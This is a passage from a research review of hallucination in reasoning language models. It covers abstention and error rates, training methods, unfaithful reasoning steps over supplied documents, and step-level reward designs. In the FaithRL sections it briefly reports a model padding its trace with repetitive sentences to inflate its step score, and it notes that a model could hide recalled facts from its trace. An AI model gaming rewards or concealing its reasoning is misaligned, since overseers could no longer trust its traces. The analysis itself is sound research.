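Scores have since risen a lot. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and its scores imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Both models ran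 at high effort settings, so the main difference between them is how often they answer when they don't know.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answers more often when uncertain. The change from o1 to o3 was similar.

The rankings do not separate reasoning models from the rest. The lowest hallucination rate in version 1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. In the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B running without reasoning. That small model knows very little and got the lowest rate by abstaining on nearly every question it could not answer. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparing the same model at different reasoning settings.

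### The same model with reasoning on and off

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, made that comparison for six models on SimpleQA and FRAMES. Most FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, require several facts. The models had no search tool. The prompt told them to answer only when sure, except for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused more than 80% of the questions with that instruction.

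Zhao and colleagues report the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the last two columns are calculated from these. Each cell gives the figure with reasoning off, then on. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, "off" means the minimal setting, which produced no reasoning tokens.

| Model and question set | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong, as % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
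| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 75.0 → 19.7 | 42 → 19 |
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| GPT-5 mini, FRAMES | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 16.1 → 22.1 | 74 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 58.0 → 41.3 | 60 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
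| Claude Sonnet 4, FRAMES | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 | 7.6 → 10.1 | 45 → 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 | 89 → 69 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |
| Qwen3-14B, FRAMES | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 54.4 → 47.6 | 81 → 65 |

Reasoning increased the number of wrong answers in only four of the twelve rows, and in all four the model also abstained less. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA because it abstained on 58% of the questions, and GPT-5 gave fewer on FRAMES because it abstained on 75%. Among the questions the models answered, the share of wrong answers fell with reasoning in eleven of the twelve rows. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA, where the prompts differed because the one for reasoning mode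 included an instruction to use the whole thinking budget.

OpenAI has said that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. On SimpleQA, the model gave twice as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones with reasoning, which supports this. On FRAMES it gave more wrong answers with reasoning, but it attempted 80% of the questions instead of 25%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell by more than half.

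Reasoning makes some models answer less often. The two Qwen3 models abstained much more on SimpleQA with reasoning on, and their accuracy did not improve. They made fewer errors almost entirely because they declined more questions.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment varied how long 14 models reasoned on three question sets. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, as reasoning traces grew roughly eightfold or more, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5, this increase cancels most of the reduction in errors from turning reasoning on, but not the gain in correct answers.

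Most of the new errors with longer reasoning came from questions on which the model had previously abstained (95% for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA). Grok-3 mini was one of the few models that made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mainly by abstaining. Of the SimpleQA questions it stopped answering incorrectly, it abstained on 93% and answered only 7% correctly.

The traces suggest how a model moves from abstaining to answering. Asked when a researcher received an award, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it invented supporting details and went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It fits the earlier finding that traces with a false supporting fact end in a wrong answer more often.

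They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence, because the same distance from the start is a smaller percentage of a longer trace.

With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out before it finished reasoning and then abstained. With 512 tokens it could finish, and it sometimes gave a confident wrong answer instead.

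There is also a mathematical limit on what longer reasoning can do without outside information. Write A for the correct answer, M for the trained model, T for everything the model writes while reasoning and R for its final answer. The trace depends on the truth only through the model, so the dependence runs along a chain:

A → M → T → R.

I(A; R) stands for how much R reveals about A. By a standard result, the data-processing inequality, no step along such a chain can add information about A, so for any given question

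I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

If there are m equally likely answers, a second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate:

P(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

If a model is asked which day of the year an obscure person was born (m = 365) and has stored nothing about it, then I(A; M) = 0 and the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the model reasons. The true rate is over 99%, because the model can only guess. This limit is consistent with the recall gains described earlier, which involved facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

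The formula counts an abstention as a failure, so it does not predict how many false statements a model makes. That also depends on how often the model answers:

P(wrong answer) = P(model answers) × P(wrong, given that it answers).

When a model doesn't know a fact, almost every answer it gives about that fact is wrong. If longer reasoning makes the model answer more of these questions, its errors therefore rise by almost as much. Zhao and colleagues measured this change in willingness to answer but did not establish its cause.

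### Training routes that damage recall

The way developers train reasoning models may be one cause of their factual errors. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained in three ways with the models their developers started from, or the nearest available versions.

Developers of the major models usually fine-tune a model on examples of long reasoning, then train it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All four models trained this way improved on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 got 28.5%, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, while the other three gained one point or less.

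Other developers use reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning first. The three models trained this way did much worse on TriviaQA, where MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% and DeepMath-Zero from 54.5% to 34.4%. The rest use distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning that a stronger model wrote, with no reinforcement learning of its own. All five distilled models had a lower average over the two question sets. The drop ranged from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 for DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B.

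Yao and colleagues then looked for two behaviours in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same faulty reasoning without trying another approach. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the conclusion of the trace. In one example, the model concluded in its trace that Freddie Keppard founded a band, but named Fred Hager in its answer. An AI judge found these behaviours in the following percentages of wrong answers.

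| Training route (model) | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Think-answer mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (GLM-4-Z1-32B) | 5.6 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only (DeepMath-Zero) | 17.8 / 14.7 | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| Distillation (a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model) | 9.7 / 17.9 | 1.0 / 1.7 |

Even in DeepMath-Zero, at most 22% of the wrong answers on SimpleQA showed either behaviour, so most errors have some other cause. The low mismatch figures are more relevant to whether facts pass from trace to answer. When a trace reached a wrong conclusion, the answer usually repeated it, but this agreement does not prove that the answer came from the trace.

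These results are limited evidence about hallucination because Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy. An abstention counted the same as a false answer, as did a trace that repeated itself until it ran out of space without giving an answer. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero clearly became worse at answering questions, but it may not have stated more falsehoods.

Their calibration check bears more directly on guessing. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of the ten answers that agreed with it as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of training, but grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. They also tried to predict correct answers from the models' internal states. That test deserves little weight because nine of its ten reported accuracies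 are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a mistake.

The sample is small, and the routes differ in more than their order of steps. All three models without prior fine-tuning came from research projects, while the models with both stages include flagship products. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves and say that a proper test would control the training data and the number of steps. Their results show that a reasoning model can be worse at recall than the model it was trained from, but they don't establish why.

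### Questions about things that do not exist

Abstention is easier to test when no correct answer exists. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never occurred in a very large collection of text. Any answer that treats one of these as real counts as a hallucination.

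In one study, models were asked whether each of a sample of invented terms existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Among the models classed as reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b at low effort hallucinated 47% of the time, averaged over the four questions, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 did so 45% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 11% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 7%. But Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest rate at 69%, and Mistral 7B reached 40%.

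The wording of the question mattered a great deal. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but supplied an answer for 73% when asked where they came from. A question that assumes its subject is real evidently leads the model to supply the missing details.

At medium effort, the average for gpt-oss-20b improved from 47% to 29%, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found for the same model on real questions. Part of this improvement may come from how Jung and Gonen scored the attempts. They counted only those that reached a final answer, and at higher effort the model often reasoned until it hit the length limit. If this happened more often on terms that the model would eventually have accepted, the remaining attempts would make its results look better than they should.

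The comparison between groups has the same weakness as the one between o1 and o3, since the models differ in much besides reasoning. The groups are also loosely defined. Jung and Gonen put Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-8B outside the reasoning group, although both can reason before they answer, and both did well, at 14% and 5%.

In 23 of the 64 abstentions they read, the model declined the question but made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or non-existent. A refusal can therefore also introduce unrequested claims from memory.

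### Correct answers that reasoning overturns

A model can answer a question correctly without reasoning but get it wrong with reasoning, and average accuracy doesn't show these cases. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* calls these errors thinking-induced hallucinations and counts them on TriviaQA for five sizes of Qwen3. In the paper's example, Qwen3 correctly answers without reasoning that Australia administers Christmas Island. With reasoning, it confuses the island with British territories and answers the United Kingdom.

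| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | Wrong in both modes (%) | Wrong, then right with reasoning (%) | Right, then wrong with reasoning (%) | Right in both modes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 62.98 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 19.32 |
| 4 | 48.06 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 33.96 |
| 8 | 36.08 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 44.68 |
| 14 | 30.43 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 52.36 |
| 32 | 28.60 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 54.92 |

At every model size, reasoning corrected more answers than it made wrong. However, it made wrong 14% of the answers that the 8-billion-parameter model had got right without reasoning, and 10% of those of the largest model. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because both modes involve random sampling and a second run without reasoning would also get some previously correct answers wrong. The table does not include such a run for comparison.

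As a remedy, the paper proposes MARGO, a modified form of reinforcement learning. In the usual form, a model makes several reasoned attempts at a question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reasoned answer can thus be reinforced for beating other reasoned answers, even if the model would have done better by answering directly, without reasoning. MARGO puts six reasoned attempts and two direct ones into each group.

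Suppose a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, that both direct attempts are right, and that two of the six reasoned ones are right. The average of the reasoned attempts alone is −0.33, so a correct one stands 1.33 above it and a wrong one 0.67 below. With the direct attempts included, the average is 0, and the distances become 1 above and 1 below. Training then pushes harder against the wrong traces and rewards the correct ones less. In general, leaving out a scaling factor, a reasoned attempt with score R receives

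(R − μ_T) + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N),

where μ_T and μ_N are the average scores with and without reasoning, and α is the share of reasoned attempts, here 0.75. The second term is negative whenever reasoning hurts.

Over six question sets, this training method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with reasoning from 27.6% to 29.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 27.9%. Qwen3-4B improved from 22.8% to 25.5%, but the gain nearly vanished when training used random questions instead of ones where answering with and without reasoning gave clearly different results. The gains are small, but they show that training can change how often reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

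MARGO's results don't show that the model makes fewer false statements. The reward was −1 for every reply that was not correct, including "I don't know", so a wrong guess was penalized no more than an abstention. An evaluation that counted abstentions separately from wrong answers might find that both correct and wrong answers increased, as they did with o3.

### A general law, or training and guessing

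In nearly all comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, the answers it chose to give were more often right with reasoning. Reasoning therefore does not, as a general rule, make closed-book answers less reliable. Reports of the opposite mostly compare different models or count errors without accounting for how many questions each model attempted.

Reasoning, especially longer reasoning, changes how often a model answers when it doesn't know the fact, and it makes many models answer more often. The evidence for this is good because the comparisons use the same weights and change only the reasoning setting. Some ways of training a reasoning model also leave it worse at recalling facts than the model it was trained from, but the evidence for this comes from only a few models, which also differ in other ways.

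For cited answers, how readily a model guesses probably matters more than how accurate it is. The lighthouse page gives no date, so 1887 appears in the answer only if the model is willing to state a year it half remembers. It is unclear how well quiz scores predict this. A quiz makes the model choose between answering and refusing, whereas a grounded answer can name the designer, leave out the date and still look complete. A model that guesses freely on SimpleQA might therefore guess less when it has a page to work from, or it might add details more freely because no single detail is the whole answer.

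## Reasoning steps that go beyond the supplied documents

Models that are given documents and told to use nothing else still write reasoning steps that the documents do not support. Several research teams found this in 2026 by checking reasoning traces piece by piece. Some of the unsupported steps state facts from memory, as the second link requires, while others are misreadings or inventions. The teams counted all of these together, so their totals are an upper limit on the number of steps that come from memory.

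### Checking a trace one step at a time

Pham and colleagues built GRACE to find the steps at which a model departs from its documents. Under the definition given earlier, every claim that a context-faithful step introduces must be supported by the passages or follow validly from them, for instance by combining facts from two passages or applying a rule that a passage states. One claim that fails both conditions makes the step context-unfaithful, even if the claim is true. Gekhman and colleagues found that listing related facts on the way to an answer helps in closed-book recall, but this would count as unfaithful here unless the passages contain those facts.

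The questions come from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require a model to link facts from several Wikipedia passages, with irrelevant passages mixed in. ReClor and LogiQA contain logic questions from examinations, each about one short text. The team used an AI filter to remove logic questions that need information from outside the text.

The traces came from eight open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, drawn from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. The models were prompted to write numbered steps, each citing the passages it used, with the instruction "Do NOT introduce any information that is not present in the references."

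For the test set, people labelled all 2,044 steps in 437 traces. Two annotators worked on each trace independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement on whether a step was faithful, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Researchers found that 44.0% of the steps on MuSiQue and 49.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA were unfaithful, compared with about 30% on the logic datasets. One likely reason is that when a question involves several passages, a model can make a mistake each time it connects one to the next.

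These rates are probably higher than usual, because the team chose the test set to be difficult. Three AI judges first labelled all 160,000 traces that the models produced, and the team picked traces on which the judges disagreed, which left out most of the obviously sound and obviously bad ones. In a separate experiment in the same paper, AI judges marked about 22% of Qwen3-8B's steps as unfaithful. In the test set, human annotators marked an average of 43.7% of steps as unfaithful for the five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which included Qwen3-8B. Part of that difference may be because the AI judges were more lenient than people.

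Larger models did better. The three open-weight models of 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8% across all four question sets. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 58.1%. The examples were hard, but even Gemma-4-31B, which had the lowest rate, broke a plain instruction in 16.1% of its steps.

The traces also differ from those of a reasoning model because they are visible replies to a request for numbered steps. A model may keep to its documents more carefully in such replies than in a private trace, where nobody has asked for citations.

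### How much of this is memory

The annotators sorted unfaithful steps into categories. On the two multi-passage sets, these were:

- groundedness violation, in which no passage supports the claim
- contradiction, in which a passage says the opposite
- confusion, in which the model attaches a fact from the passages to the wrong person or thing
- evidence neglect, in which the model overlooks something in the passages, for instance by calling it missing

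Groundedness violations were the largest group of errors, at 46.2%. Given the error rates above, roughly one step in five in these difficult traces included a claim that no passage supported.

The category covers outside knowledge, invention and inference that goes further than the evidence allows, so it doesn't isolate claims from memory. Pham and colleagues give a clear example of outside knowledge. The task was to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorovic's team has its headquarters. Qwen3.5-27B wrote that the club IF Brommapojkarna "is actually based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm", and that Malmö FF is based in Malmö. Both statements are true, but neither was in the passages. The model used them to choose Stockholm and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport.

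The last step of that trace repeats that the club is based in Stockholm, this time citing two passages, and the annotators accepted it as faithful. They may have done so because one passage mentions a move from the club to its "Stockholm rival". But the trace shows how a fact openly recalled from memory can reappear two steps later with a citation.

In another trace, about the film director Mario Bava, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote that the passages did not give his place of death. It then chose Rome, because the only Polish embassy they mentioned was there and the question seemed to imply it. The annotators recorded an unsupported inference. Bava did die in Rome, so the model's memory may have contributed to the choice, but the text of the step doesn't show whether it did.

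The split between memory and invention can only be roughly estimated, because the two critic models differ too much to give a reliable figure. While developing its categories, the team had an AI model describe errors freely, and then grouped similar descriptions. With Gemma-4-31B as the critic, 7.7% of the descriptions for the multi-passage sets were grouped under intruding external knowledge and 21.8% under fabricated facts, a ratio of about one to three. With Qwen3.5-27B, the corresponding groups had 315 and about 2,700 steps, or about one to nine.

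The two critics also could not see where a claim came from. A critic can identify outside knowledge only if it can tell that the claim is true, so a misremembered fact would probably look like a fabrication. If the lighthouse in the earlier example went into service in 1878, a model that misremembered the date as 1887 would appear to have made it up. Claims from memory can also fall into the other categories. If a document says Australia's capital is Sydney and the model writes "Canberra", a critic would label the step "contradiction".

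The examples do show that documents don't always suppress recall. The passages that suppressed trained answers in earlier work were unrelated to the topic, whereas the documents here were on topic and, in the airport example, left a small gap that the model filled from memory despite the instruction.

### Right answers after unsupported steps

Of the multi-passage traces that contained at least one unfaithful step, 51.6% still reached the right answer. This can happen because the remembered fact is correct, as with the airport, or because a later step corrects the error. In one logic question, Qwen3-8B first accepted that a man who sold a bicycle with bad brakes had committed fraud, then noticed that the rule requires the seller to know about the defect, and chose the right option.

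A later section covers the separate question of whether a step that goes beyond the documents influenced the answer. But anyone who checks only final answers, including developers who train models this way, will miss about half of the traces with a problem.

### Small reasoning models

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that reasoning models write by default. They gave small models a text and a question, and told them to answer "only based on the knowledge provided". A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the text supported the answer and each sentence of the trace. It treated sentences with no factual content, such as "Wait, I need to think", as harmless.

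The table gives results in percent for two models on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The smaller one is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning.

| | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the article supports | 67.4 | 92.0 |
| Traces with no unfaithful sentence | 6.0 | 28.4 |
| Traces with no unfaithful sentence among the key ones | 39.1 | 52.9 |
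| Unfaithful sentences in traces with a correct answer | 21.0 | 8.3 |
| Unfaithful sentences in traces with a wrong answer | 40.6 | 19.7 |

Much of the gap between 67.4% and 6% comes from how answers and traces are counted. An answer is one short statement, while a trace passes only if every sentence in it does. If 21% of sentences are unfaithful and errors are independent, a 12-sentence trace has a 0.79¹² chance of having no unfaithful sentences, or about 6%. Per sentence, the smaller model's traces were about as faithful as its answers, since the article failed to support 33% of the answers and between 21% and 41% of the trace sentences. This comparison still favors the traces somewhat, because the harmless filler sentences lower their error rate.

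The 39.1% figure excludes sentences that have little to do with the answer. To find the sentences that mattered, Nie and colleagues deleted each sentence of the trace in turn and measured how much less predictable the answer became for the model. They kept the sentence whose removal had the largest effect, then found the earlier sentence that mattered most to that one, and so on back to the article. More than 60% of the smaller model's traces had at least one unfaithful sentence among those kept.

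They also tested whether the errors could do harm when the original answer was right. GPT-5.2 read traces with a correct answer and an unfaithful sentence, and wrote five new questions about the same article designed to trigger the same mistake. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of the resulting questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are inflated because the team kept whichever of the five questions produced the most errors, but they suggest that many of the unfaithful sentences were real misunderstandings of the article rather than recalled facts. The judge's instructions, like GRACE's categories, don't separate misreadings from information added from outside the text.

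### What a reward for the answer reinforces

Reinforcement learning may be one reason unsupported steps persist. A common form, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so an attempt that contains an unsupported step can still be reinforced if its answer is right.

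| Steps | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supported by the page | Right | 1 | +0.5 |
| One taken from memory | Right | 1 | +0.5 |
| All supported by the page | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| One taken from memory | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

Training makes all the text in the two successful attempts more likely, including the step from memory. It makes the supported steps in the third attempt less likely, although the only mistake may have been at the end. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two biases of answer-only rewards, which favor lucky guesses and penalize sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

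As with the reward in MARGO's training, answering "I don't know" to a question that has an answer scores no higher than a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scores higher on average, and a fact recalled from memory is often a good guess.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer-only rewards nevertheless improve reasoning on average. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. With many attempts per question, the average advantage, meaning the reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread σ of the rewards, is

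(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning, and

−p(α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning.

If α is greater than β, training therefore favours sound reasoning overall, even though it reinforces individual lucky guesses. In mathematics, it is reasonable to assume that α is greater. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after such training, counting an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and an AI judge approved the reasoning. The trained model did better however many attempts they allowed.

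Their argument only partly applies to documents. Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.8. If unsupported steps reach the right answer 20% of the time (β = 0.2), the advantages are +0.6 and −0.6, so training strongly favours using the documents. If they do so 70% of the time (β = 0.7), the advantages are only about +0.12 and −0.12. The second case describes a model with a good memory answering questions about well-known subjects, because recalling the answer works nearly as well as reading it. When the documents are incomplete or wrong, β may even exceed α, and training would then favour memory.

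Sound reasoning also means something different in the two settings. Wen and colleagues ask whether the logic is accurate and complete. The statement that Bromma is a district of Stockholm would pass that test, but it is not context-faithful. Their theorem gives no reason to prefer information from a retrieved document over accurate information from memory.

### What happens to traces in training

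Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on GRACE's source questions. One version used a reward for the answer alone, based on its word overlap (F1) with the reference answer. Another added a reward equal to the share of reasoning steps that a separate checker classified as faithful. The checker was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on GRACE's labelled steps. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then scored the traces. The table's last column gives the share of steps each rated faithful, in that order.

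| Qwen3 size | Training | Answer score, multi-passage questions | Faithful steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 17.7 | 67.7 / 68.2 |
| | Answer reward | 39.1 | 63.6 / 64.8 |
| | Answer and step reward | 40.1 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 49.1 | 77.3 / 74.3 |
| | Answer reward | 53.8 | 77.7 / 75.6 |
| | Answer and step reward | 55.2 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 53.2 | 78.3 / 78.4 |
| | Answer reward | 60.2 | 76.1 / 77.5 |
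| | Answer and step reward | 63.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

When models were trained with only the answer reward, their answers improved at every size. Their reasoning traces became less faithful at 1.7B and slightly less faithful at 8B, but slightly more faithful at 4B. The changes at 4B and 8B are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

Adding the step reward produced the most faithful traces at every size without reducing accuracy. The gain over the untrained model was 6 to 7 points at 1.7B, but at most 2 points at the larger sizes. The scoring may slightly favour this version. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the three judges whose votes supplied the checker's training labels, so the step reward partly trained the models to satisfy the judge that later scored them. Gemma-4-31B also comes from the same family as another of the three.

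Nie and colleagues saw a larger conflict in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. During answer-only training, its answers on NewsQA became more faithful, but fewer of its traces were free of unfaithful sentences. A single unfaithful sentence is enough to fail a trace on this measure, so scores fall as traces get longer. During training, the answer-only version wrote about 1,030 tokens per question, compared with 340 for the version trained with their own method, so length may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

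Gui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue questions, some of which the supplied documents could not answer. Under answer-only rewards, the share of faithful steps barely changed from its initial 51.4%. Unlike GRACE, they count a step as faithful only if it uses facts from the minimal set needed for the answer, so a supported but irrelevant remark fails. Their prompt also let the model use its own knowledge as well as the documents.

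In the three studies, rewarding only the answer sometimes made traces less faithful and never made them much more faithful. None of the studies measured whether this training increased recall from memory.

### Rewarding the steps

The obvious remedy is to score the steps as well as the answer. Nie et al. and Gui et al. developed separate methods for doing this, both called FaithRL.

In Nie and colleagues' version, a small checking model, HHEM-2.1, compares every sentence of the trace with the supplied text. If the answer is wrong, the whole trace scores −1. If the answer is right, each faithful sentence scores +1 and each unfaithful one −1. A step from memory is therefore penalized even when it leads to the right answer. Against human labels on 200 responses, the checker had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, so some of the rewards are wrong.

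When its sentences are scored, a model can easily raise its score by writing many true sentences that add nothing. During training, when asked which of two films had the director born earlier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly restated who directed each film, adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. The team therefore subtracted points for repeated phrases and for sentences that closely resembled an earlier one. The step reward in the GRACE experiment is an average over steps with no such deduction, so padding could raise it too.

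The other part of the method is truncated resampling:

1. The model writes a trace, and the checker looks for the first unfaithful sentence.
2. The program cuts the trace just before that sentence.
3. The model continues from the cut, which gives a second trace with the same beginning.
4. Training compares the two.

If the original trace scores −1 and the revised one +1, their shared beginning gets the average, 0, while the old continuation gets −1 and the new one +1. Training therefore penalizes only the original text from the unfaithful sentence onward. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the revised trace scored higher than the original 83% of the time.

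The next table averages results over five question sets. "Supported" is the percentage of answers that the supplied text supports, and "accuracy" measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Answer reward only | Step rewards and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Supported | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
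| Qwen3-0.6B | Supported | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supported | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
| | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

Both measures improved for all three models. The traces also improved. On NewsQA, the share of unfaithful sentences in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. These are rates per sentence, so shorter traces can't explain the fall.

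The comparison with answer-only training is less convincing. That training made the 1.5-billion-parameter model less accurate, even on HotpotQA, which supplied some of the training questions. Rewarding right answers should not lower accuracy, so the run may have gone badly. Comparing results before and after the full method is safer, and it shows much smaller gains for the two Qwen3 models, which were better to begin with.

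Resampling contributed more than the step scores. When the team removed only resampling, the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that were supported fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, about where it had been before training. The model's accuracy fell to 54.3%, still well above where it started. Penalizing unfaithful sentences did not by itself make the answers more faithful to the text. The model seems to have also needed examples of how to continue without such sentences.

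Gui and colleagues base the reward on whether the answer is right, but apply it to only some of the reasoning steps. After a right answer, training reinforces only the supported steps, and after a wrong one it penalizes only the unsupported steps. The share of faithful steps in Qwen2.5-7B's traces rose from 51.4% to 82.5%.

They also changed the reward for the answer. If the untrained model answers a share x of questions correctly and a share y wrongly, a right answer gets a reward of y, a wrong one gets −x, and declining a question that the documents answer gets 0. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B started with x = 0.592 and y = 0.163, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163) = 78% likely to be right. Under the simplest reward, any chance of being right is enough.

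The changed answer reward prevented more wrong answers than the step filter. Averaged over three question sets, ordinary GRPO left 14.4% of answers wrong. The step filter alone reduced this to 12.0%, the changed reward alone to 8.8%, and the two together to 7.3%. With both, the model answered 82.4% of questions correctly, about as many as with ordinary GRPO, while either change alone lowered that share by at least three points. For one test question, the team had removed the document that named the site of an uprising. The model with ordinary training answered "Haiti", and the model trained with the new method answered that the documents did not give a specific location.

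Rewards of this kind act on what a model writes in its trace, but the trace may not include everything that shapes the answer. A model that loses points for writing "I recall 1887" could learn to leave that sentence out and still put 1887 in the answer. Nie and colleagues' reward would not detect this, because it checks the answer only for correctness, not for support in the text.

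## Unsupported claims in summaries and other grounded tasks

Unsupported reasoning steps matter to readers mainly if they affect the finished text. Summaries are a good place to look for such effects because the article contains everything the model needs. A model answering a question has a reason to turn to memory if its documents lack the answer, but a summary can leave out whatever the article omits. Summaries usually have no citation markers, but readers assume that everything in them comes from the article, so a remembered fact misleads them in much the same way as the cited lighthouse date.

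### DeepSeek-R1 and three other reasoning models

Vectara sells software for answering questions from documents and tools for detecting hallucinations in the answers, and runs a public leaderboard of hallucination in summaries. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a hallucination rate of 14.3% for the reasoning model R1, compared with 3.9% for V3, the chat model that preceded it.

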